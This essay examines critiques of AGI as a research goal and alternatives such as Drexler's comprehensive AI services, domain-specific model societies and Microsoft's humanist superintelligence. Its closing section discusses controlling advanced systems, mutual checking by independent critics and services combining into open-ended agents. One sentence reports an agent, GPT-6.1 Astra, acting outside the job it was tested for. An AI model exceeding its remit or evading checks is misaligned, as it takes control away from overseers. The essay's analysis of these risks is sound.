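Raji and colleagues also cite Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. These benchmarks attracted effort that helped hardly anyone, but nobody regarded classifying mushrooms as AGI. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave AGI aside to study claims about single skills such as vision or language. They accept that benchmarks are useful, and their criticism would apply equally to researchers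 who only wanted better image recognition.

### Consensus, method, values and exclusion

The trap most closely tied to the word "AGI" is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the range of published definitions and to news articles that repeat claims about AGI uncritically. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, by their co-author Salvaggio (2025), describes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Their description of AGI shifted from a system that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better, to systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio observes that the second description could include calculators.

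Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that people who talk about AGI tend to ignore disagreement about the concept. Such disagreement isn't necessarily harmful. They cite an argument that disputes over the meaning of "privacy" are useful because they let the concept adapt to new technology.

Another trap is bad science. AI researchers often fail to state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, or present an exploratory finding as if they had set out to test it. The paper gives the example of a 2022 study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that "every single problem we highlight is one that exists independently of AGI", but that vague talk of AGI makes them worse.

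Researchers can also present a choice of values as a purely technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example, and their point is supported by the fact that this measure depends on which reference machine is chosen. Some psychologists have made a similar mistake about human intelligence, though, and researchers can avoid it by publishing and defending the weights behind their definition of AGI.

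Another trap is exclusion, in which the people AI affects and experts from other fields have little say in its goals. Some of the paper's evidence concerns failures in ordinary products, which the pursuit of AGI didn't cause. For example, image recognition software was still mistaking Black people for gorillas more than eight years after users first reported the problem. The paper's point about computing power is more specific to AGI. Current AGI projects need more computing power than even leading universities can afford, so a few large companies have the most influence over what the field tries to do.

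### The goal lottery

A goal lottery occurs when incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that its scientific, engineering or social merits don't justify. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main historical example is neural networks. Most researchers neglected deep networks for decades, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks returned in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available. Sara Hooker calls this influence of hardware on research the "hardware lottery".

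Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find similar pressures on research today. A definition of AGI based on paid work directs effort towards whatever sells. Researchers gain money and reputation by topping a popular benchmark, even when the score is a poor guide to how well a system works in real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat sceptical even of ARC, Chollet's series of puzzle tests. Its makers hoped it would encourage more varied research, but media attention has turned it into another contest for the top score. The signs that Gemini 3 Deep Think had trained on similar puzzles fit this worry.

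These examples show convincingly that luck and fashion influence research, but they are little evidence about AGI in particular. The neglect of neural networks began long before anyone used the term "AGI". ImageNet, one of the benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticise, helped to end that neglect when a neural network's clear win in its 2012 contest persuaded many researchers to take the method seriously. Salvaggio accepts that goal lotteries are "not exclusive to AGI". His example is funded research that relies on consumer data and social media statistics because they are easy to obtain, and companies would have that incentive even if they had never heard of AGI.

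The most direct evidence that pursuing AGI displaces other work would be figures on which problems receive money and what researchers publish, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't provide any. A fall in the share of spending on other problems wouldn't be enough by itself. If total spending on AI research rose from $10 billion to $100 billion while the share for problems unrelated to AGI fell from 50% to 10%, spending on those problems would still double, from $5 billion to $10 billion. Research on them could still suffer if AGI projects had hired most of the skilled researchers or bought most of the chips.

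There is some indirect evidence that useful work can fall out of fashion. A report on the future of AI by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, describes formal reasoning as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI (AAAI, 2025). Formal reasoning guarantees that its conclusions follow from its premises, and engineers still use it to verify computer hardware and software. But generative AI brings in customers now, so companies would have a reason to favour it whether or not they hoped to reach AGI.

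### Generality debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now and cause more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues adapt the term to describe relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings that researchers give to "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, whether it can learn any task, and how well it handles data unlike its training data. They also cite a 2024 paper which found that most papers don't define generality even when their argument depends on it. Other work they cite suggests that "holistic" benchmarks are often collections of unrelated tests that may not match what users need.

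In a hypothetical hospital, a postponed decision might be which setting to use on a system that looks for tumours in scans. One setting finds 9 out of 10 tumours but sends 50 healthy patients for further tests, while another finds 8 and sends 10. A better model might improve the results at both settings, but somebody would still have to decide how many unnecessary tests are acceptable to find one more tumour. If the developer and the hospital each leave this decision to the other, doctors may start relying on the system without anyone having chosen its setting.

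People can also use the promise of AGI to justify putting off political action. Salvaggio objects to those who increase energy use now in the hope that AGI will later explain how to solve the climate crisis. Hanna and Bender report that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said AI's emissions needn't worry us because AGI will solve climate change. This harm depends on AGI being the goal, because a promised system that solves everything can serve as an excuse for almost any delay in cutting emissions, while a program that reads scans can't. Salvaggio, Hanna and Bender give examples of this reasoning but don't measure how often it has changed a decision.

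Developers sometimes have good reason to postpone choosing a system's purpose, because nobody yet knows what it will be good for. OpenAI didn't design GPT-4 for medical exams, for example, but it did very well on them with good prompting. A rule that developers must list every use in advance would have ruled out such discoveries. Adapting a system later can also take few resources, as it did when OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. The disadvantages of waiting are greatest when people have already begun to depend on the system, or when the harm is hard to undo.

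### Testing a system with no stated purpose

A tester needs to know what a system is for. Gebru and Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, argued in 2024 that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but can't properly test an undefined system for safety. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues likewise argue that "standard operating conditions" are hard to identify for a system that its makers advertise as able to act in any environment.

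If a hospital tests a system on 3,000 scans, picked at random from the kind the system will handle, and finds no serious errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000. This works only if future scans come from the same population. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the jobs people might one day give a general system, so no number of successful trials would support the same conclusion about all of them.

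But the hospital doesn't need a guarantee about every job. It can test a general model on its own scans and learn as much about that use as it would from testing a specialised product. Gebru and Torres's objection is therefore strong against a claim that a system is safe for every use, but much weaker against a particular use. The objection is somewhat stronger when the system is an agent that can act outside the job it was tested for, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

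Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead of AGI. They also claim, more controversially, that the movement to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and a group of related ideologies that they call TESCREAL. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. The argument about testing does not depend on who is right.

### Who benefits from the term

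Hanna and Bender think the vagueness has a purpose. They argue that most definitions of AGI suit the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it, and that the term helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. At the White House in January 2025, for example, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank joined Donald Trump to launch Stargate, a data centre project, and promised that AGI would come very soon, followed by a superintelligence that would solve problems people had never thought they could solve.

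It seems clear that promoters benefit from the term AGI because it promises a lot and commits them to little. It is less clear that definitions of AGI generally favour the people who write them. On Google DeepMind's own scale, the systems of about 2024 ranked low. The profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, so that definition suited Microsoft better than OpenAI.

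Hanna and Bender also say that "AI" used to evoke the same sense of awesome power until marketers overused it. If so, dropping "AGI" might do little good, since companies could switch to another word. Son had already moved on to "superintelligence" in the same speech.

### The AAAI survey

Many AI researchers apparently don't regard AGI as the field's first priority. In a survey in AAAI's report, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred.

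The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with physical bodies. If a third of all respondents answered the question about AGI, the 77% would be only about 120 people. The companies building the largest models were probably under-represented.

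The wording is a bigger problem because the two options aren't opposites. Someone could want to build AGI and also want its benefits to justify its risks, and few people would say they prefer an unacceptable balance. Other answers suggest that many respondents accepted AGI research under certain conditions. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control.

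The survey also found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI, so pursuing it directly may have seemed unpromising. They answered before GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, and their views could have changed in either direction since. The survey is reasonable evidence that these researchers didn't want AGI to take precedence over safety and usefulness, but it isn't evidence that the goal of AGI had led them to work on the wrong problems.

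### Shared goals and separate projects

A contested goal can still organise useful research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention fairness, for which computer scientists have produced incompatible mathematical definitions that show exactly what people disagree about. Disputes about AGI have similarly led researchers to build tests of learning efficiency and long-term memory. Geoffrey Irving's defence of a vague goal also applies here, as long as the next steps are the same for everyone.

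A laboratory can pursue AGI and still work on other problems. DeepMind built AlphaFold while pursuing general intelligence, and the AAAI report cites it as an example of how a specialised system can speed up science. AlphaFold succeeded because its designers set AGI aside and worked on proteins, but the company's broader ambition evidently didn't prevent them from doing so. However, a few famous successes don't show which other projects the laboratories turned down.

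Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better rather than abandon it, and they admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps they describe. They still reject this reply, partly because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to give the whole field a single vision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and to divide computing power more evenly among them.

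This objection is stronger against AGI as the goal of a whole field than as the goal of one company. It also assumes that the resources would be available for something else. Investors who paid for data centres in the hope of AGI might otherwise have put some of the money into property or advertising rather than communication aids. The objection applies better to people's time than to money, because an engineer who spends five years raising a benchmark score can't spend those years working on communication aids.

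## AGI and the targets proposed in its place

If researchers pursued many specific goals instead of AGI, someone would have to pay for a separate system for each goal. The developer of a general system pays the largest cost once. Suppose a general system costs 1,000 to build and 2 to set up for each task, while a specialised system costs 12 per task. The general system saves 10 per task, so it recovers its building cost after 100 tasks.

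The general system may also do each task a little worse. If the weaker results add 5 per task, its total becomes 1,000 + 7n. It then saves only 5 per task, and the tie moves to 200 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Specialists | General system, equal results | General system, weaker results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 1,100 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 200 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 400 | 4,800 | 1,800 | 3,800 |

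If the loss were 10 per task, the general system would never reach a tie, however many tasks it did. A developer might remove a loss of 5 by spending 3 per task on fine-tuning, which would put the tie at about 143 tasks.

Once somebody has built the general system, the 1,000 no longer affects the choice. A new specialist is then worth its cost of 12 only if the general system would lose more than 10 on that task. On these figures, a world with good general systems would still have specialists, but only for tasks where a small difference in quality matters a great deal or the general system does very badly.

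### Problems that cross fields or come without warning

Some problems span several fields. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* gives the example of evaluating a new medicine, which requires both biochemistry and law. Even a narrow job can require wide knowledge, so a system can know about almost everything and still do only one job. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the example of translation. The task is only to turn text in one language into text in another, but a translator who knows chemistry, history and psychology will make fewer mistakes.

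Nobody can build a specialised system for a problem that nobody has foreseen. If an unknown disease attacks a wheat crop, the developers of such a system first have to recognise the problem, collect examples and train a model. A general system can suggest causes and tests on the first day, though its suggestions may be poor.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire others. He presents the case for this view before criticising it. Humans evolved on the African savannah but settled in deserts, tundra and tropical forests by inventing clothes, shelters and farming. He also cites a 2007 study which found that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, perhaps because they cope better with unfamiliar dangers. Both examples support the value of being able to learn much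 more strongly than the value of already having many skills.

### Whether the world needs more general minds

On this argument, generality is valuable only as a means to something else. The wheat farmer wants a healthy crop, and if a specialised program saved it sooner, she would have no reason to prefer a general one. But money is also valuable only for what it buys, and people still keep some in reserve because they don't know what they will need. Generality is similarly useful when future needs are uncertain. This can justify building in breadth that is likely to be needed, but not pursuing super-generality for its own sake.

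Another objection is that a machine that merely equalled one person would add little, because there are already more than eight billion people. Goldfeder and colleagues think AI is most valuable where people are weak, such as in statistics with very many variables or in modelling complex mechanisms.

Human experts are scarce, however, especially at a price people can afford. The world's eight billion people don't help a village that has no doctor. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, hopes for a system that makes excellent medical knowledge available everywhere (Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). Software is cheap to copy, so a system that only matched a human expert could still be very valuable. This is a reason to want cheap expertise, but a specialized medical system could supply that as well as a general one.

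### The evolutionary record

Klotz mainly argues that evolution provides little evidence for the long-run value of general intelligence. He prefers to judge a species by how long it lasts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Without anything like general intelligence, horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for around 3 billion. He argues that people judge success by technology and control of their surroundings because human intelligence produces them.

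Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago killed off about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammals evolved larger brains after the impact, as they spread into places the dinosaurs had left empty. Klotz also cites research that found larger-brained mammals at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

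The comparison of lifespans is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, while humans are one species. Klotz acknowledges a survivorship bias, since anyone who looks only at lineages alive today will miss the simple organisms that died out. The extinctions also can't test general intelligence, because no animal had it at the time. They do suggest that some kinds of breadth are useful. Animals with varied diets did well, while sabre-toothed cats, which Klotz mentions as an example of extreme specialisation, died out when their large prey declined. The disadvantage of long pregnancies also doesn't apply to software.

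Klotz's more serious argument is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it. Humans developed nuclear weapons about 10,000 years after agriculture, and they may soon be able to engineer pandemics. He thinks even an AGI that shared human values would carry this danger, because its power to change the world could exceed its ability to predict the results. The most compelling objection, he says, is that intelligence might also prevent extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. He answers that people have so far created threats to themselves faster than they have learned to control them.

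This pattern comes from a single species, so nobody can tell how general it is. Persistence over millions of years is also a strange test for most of what people want from AI. A migraine treatment would be worth having even if it made no difference to how long humanity lasts. Klotz's modest conclusion that evolution doesn't establish the long-run value of general intelligence is sound, and he calls his own evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. He wants AGI developers to be required to show that the risks are manageable, but he doesn't call for a ban.

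### Targets built from specialists

Drexler proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as an alternative to a single general machine. A service is a task that software performs for a person or another program, such as translating a letter or designing an aircraft part. In this plan, many task-focused systems together cover an ever wider range of work. For some of these systems, the task is to create new services. They interpret a request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, build and test the product, and improve it after people have used it.

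To show how such a collection could behave like one broad system, Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of this space, like a tile. Software converts a request into a list of numbers that marks a position, then passes the request to a nearby service. If no service covers that position, a development service has to make one, which takes longer and requires a fuller description of the task.

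Progress towards CAIS could mean covering a larger share of tasks with services, or adding new services faster. Drexler recommends tracking how much of AI research and development is automated, which he regards as a leading indicator of faster progress in AI. That would help predict how quickly new services might arrive, but not whether they would be the ones people needed. To measure coverage, a tester would have to list the tasks and weight them, as with AGI. Services for 90 of 100 kinds of task might cover only half of the work if the ten missing kinds were the most common.

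CAIS also appeared before large language models became the basis for many products. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The post interprets the report as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each task, though it acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this. In the break-even example, a foundation model lets all the specialists share the cost of 1,000. Drexler's later post, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and one of those services could be an adapted language model.

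*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* proposes a more definite arrangement, which it calls a society of domain-specific superintelligences. "Superintelligence" here means only that a system is better than people in its own field. Each member is a small language model trained on carefully chosen material from its field and on exercises generated from an explicit structure such as a knowledge graph (a network of facts and the relationships between them). A small general-purpose model, the orchestrator, divides a question into parts and sends each to the right member. For the new medicine, it would consult a legal model and a biochemical one, which would then reconcile their findings.

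The paper predicts that such societies will use far less energy, because only the relevant small models run, perhaps on a phone, and that they could "asymptotically approach the breadth of AGI" as people add members. A tester could compare a society's accuracy and energy use with those of the best large model in each field. The society would have to beat the large model in every field to support the paper's claim that a single large model is unnecessary.

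The energy saving may be smaller than it looks, because large models with expert routing also use only a small part of their weights at a time. Splitting up the work also creates more chances for error. Suppose the orchestrator divides a question correctly 95% of the time, and three specialists each give the right answer 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and all four steps must be correct, the final answer will be right only about 81% of the time. A single model that was right 85% of the time would be more accurate, unless the specialists could catch one another's mistakes.

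The training material is a further difficulty. The paper argues that current models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out exact rules and concepts. Somebody would have to build similar structures for other fields, which seems feasible for drug interactions but much harder for settling a family dispute or judging a novel. A society might therefore be excellent in fields where people had organised their knowledge and weak in the rest.

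### Targets defined by adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they refuse to call such a system general and don't want to judge progress by human performance.

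SAI handles finite resources better than a target that requires every skill at once, because a system can put off learning a task until somebody needs it. It also passes their consistency test, though mainly because they dropped the word "general". Its scope is less clear, because their formal definition covers "any task humans can do" while their summary covers "anything important that we can do". The first version requires an SAI to be able to beat people at every trivial pastime, and the second requires somebody to decide which tasks are important.

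Goldfeder and colleagues leave the same question open for tasks beyond human ability, which count only if they have utility. Utility might mean economic value or whatever society agrees on. The choice affects whether anyone could recognise an SAI, although they say it hardly affects their argument. Suppose system A learns to process a new tax form in 1 hour and to predict a new family of proteins in 100, while system B needs 10 hours for each. If the two tasks have equal weight, B is faster, averaging 10 hours to A's 50.5. An accounting firm that gives tax forms 95% of the weight would find A faster, at about 6 hours to B's 10. Speed can be measured exactly, as they say, but the ranking still depends on the weights.

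The definition also keeps a human standard, since a system must exceed people at human tasks. It sets no minimum speed for adapting, so a machine that needed 500 years to learn plumbing would technically be able to adapt to it, though too slowly to be useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues hope to reach SAI through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from patterns in unlabelled data, and through world models, which predict how a situation will change so that a system can plan. They think research has concentrated too much on models that produce text one token at a time, because errors build up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 100-token answer contains no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the answer, but a model that checks its work can recover, as o3 did on programming problems. There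 is still a reasonable case for trying several designs, whether or not SAI is the goal.

Before training a model, engineers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers or the size of each change to the weights. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) estimates that a typical applied project involves at least 50 such decisions and sometimes several hundred. A system has Artificial Adaptive Intelligence (AAI) to the extent that it performs competitively on a diverse set of tasks without needing people to choose these settings. Kriuk places AAI between systems that tune some of their own settings and general systems, which would also form their own goals. He admits that no system without hyperparameters exists.

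Counting settings is an easy but unreliable way to measure progress here, because the count can fall without the human choices disappearing. An engineer could replace 50 settings with a search program that has 3, and the new count would leave out every decision she made when writing the program. She could also fix all 50 at their usual values and hide them from the user. Even a system with no settings would have an inductive bias.

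The other half of Kriuk's definition is as loose as most definitions of AGI, since somebody must decide what counts as "competitive" and "diverse". Kriuk also treats the choice of a prompt template as a kind of hyperparameter. Some of a prompt is tuning, such as wording that happens to improve the answers, but the rest tells the system what the user wants. The shopkeeper who asked for a shorter version of her lease wouldn't benefit from a system that needed no instructions. AAI would be a better target if its measure separated the effort of making a system work from the effort of choosing its purpose.

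### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team to work towards "humanist superintelligence". Suleyman, who leads it, describes this as advanced AI that always serves people, focuses on particular problems and has limited autonomy. He contrasts it with an unlimited system built to beat everyone at everything. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

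The announcement also marked a change in Microsoft's business. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Once free of those limits, Microsoft had a commercial reason to present its project as different from its rivals'. Suleyman's aims may still be sincere, but this commercial motive is a reason to look for a way to check them.

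Suleyman gives one measured result. A system called MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the very difficult case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors reached about 20% at best and ordered many more expensive tests. This is a good measure of skill at diagnosing published puzzles, but it doesn't measure what makes the target "humanist". A tester could measure that by checking how often a system exceeded its permissions, whether people could stop it, and whether patients were better off, but he sets no standard for any of these.

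His examples also vary in breadth. Medical diagnosis is a single field, but he also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which is a much broader goal. Microsoft AI now uses the phrase more broadly too, as the heading of a home page that advertises a range of models, including one that generates images. Almost any company could say that its products serve humanity, so the phrase is even less specific than "AGI" about what is being built.

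### Whether coordinated specialists form a general system

A hospital can treat far more illnesses than any one of its doctors can. Similarly, a well-coordinated set of specialized AI models is more general than any one of them, in the sense that it can handle a wider range of tasks. A customer who sends every request to one address may not know how many models are behind it.

Drexler accepts this. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI, and that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives users a seamless way to reach them. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise want engineers to combine strong specialists where a job needs several. The definitions of AGI from OpenAI and Morris and colleagues don't require a single model, so a group of specialist systems could satisfy them if it performed well enough. Much of the dispute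 over general and specialised AI is therefore about how to build a broad system rather than whether to have one.

The members must be able to do more than their existing jobs, though. A fixed set of a thousand specialists could not deal with the wheat disease when it appeared. In CAIS, the development services provide the ability to learn, so the collection can improve even if no product learns while in use. But a service that can build a good specialist for almost any new problem would be very general. Drexler can divide that work into smaller steps, such as choosing data and testing designs, but together those steps must still cover whatever problems come up.

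Dividing knowledge among specialists may also make some discoveries less likely. Drexler argues that there is little reason to merge organic chemistry with financial management, because the people who run a chemical company need only some of what its chemists know. This is true of a well-understood business, but progress in research may depend on noticing that a method from one field would solve a problem in another. An orchestrator with only a shallow knowledge of both fields might never consult the second specialist, whereas a model trained on both has a chance of making the connection.

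### Comparing the risks

Suleyman expects systems for particular fields to be easier to control than one that keeps improving at everything. He points out that people would have to keep an ever-improving system safe permanently, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to do that. The makers of a narrower system can also withhold more from it without making it worse at its task. A translation program that receives a text, returns a translation and stops doesn't need a bank account, access to other computers or long-term plans, but an agent built to do whatever its owner asks will eventually need many of these.

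Separate systems can also check one another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. Two copies of the same model may have the same blind spots and miss nearly the full 10%. Drexler regards independent critics as an important advantage of CAIS. But specialist systems adapted from one foundation model could share its weaknesses, so their mistakes might not be independent.

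A system can be dangerous while working in a single field. A program that predicts how poisonous a chemical is would help a drug company discard harmful candidates, but somebody else could use it to search for the most poisonous ones. Removing unrelated knowledge wouldn't make it safer. Its makers also couldn't train it to avoid the subject of poisons, as they might with a general chatbot, because it is built to predict toxicity. Drexler's own list of services that developers might build includes computer hacking and military strategy. He warns that advanced services could empower people who intend harm, and that some could please the people they harm, as when a company uses AI to make a game more addictive.

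A collection of safe services may not stay safe. Drexler thinks services that work together could develop unplanned behaviour resembling that of an agent with its own aims. People could also use them to build such an agent deliberately, and he considers it possible or even likely that somebody will want one with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as it can. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects good services to make AGI easier to build.

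Klotz's worry about powerful technology applies here too. If a set of specialized systems can invent new weapons and pathogens as well as a single general system could, dividing the work among them doesn't remove the danger. It does give people more places to inspect and interrupt the work, if they use them. Suleyman acknowledges that competition makes these checks hard to carry out, because developers who accept fewer limits may move faster. He thinks companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent that.
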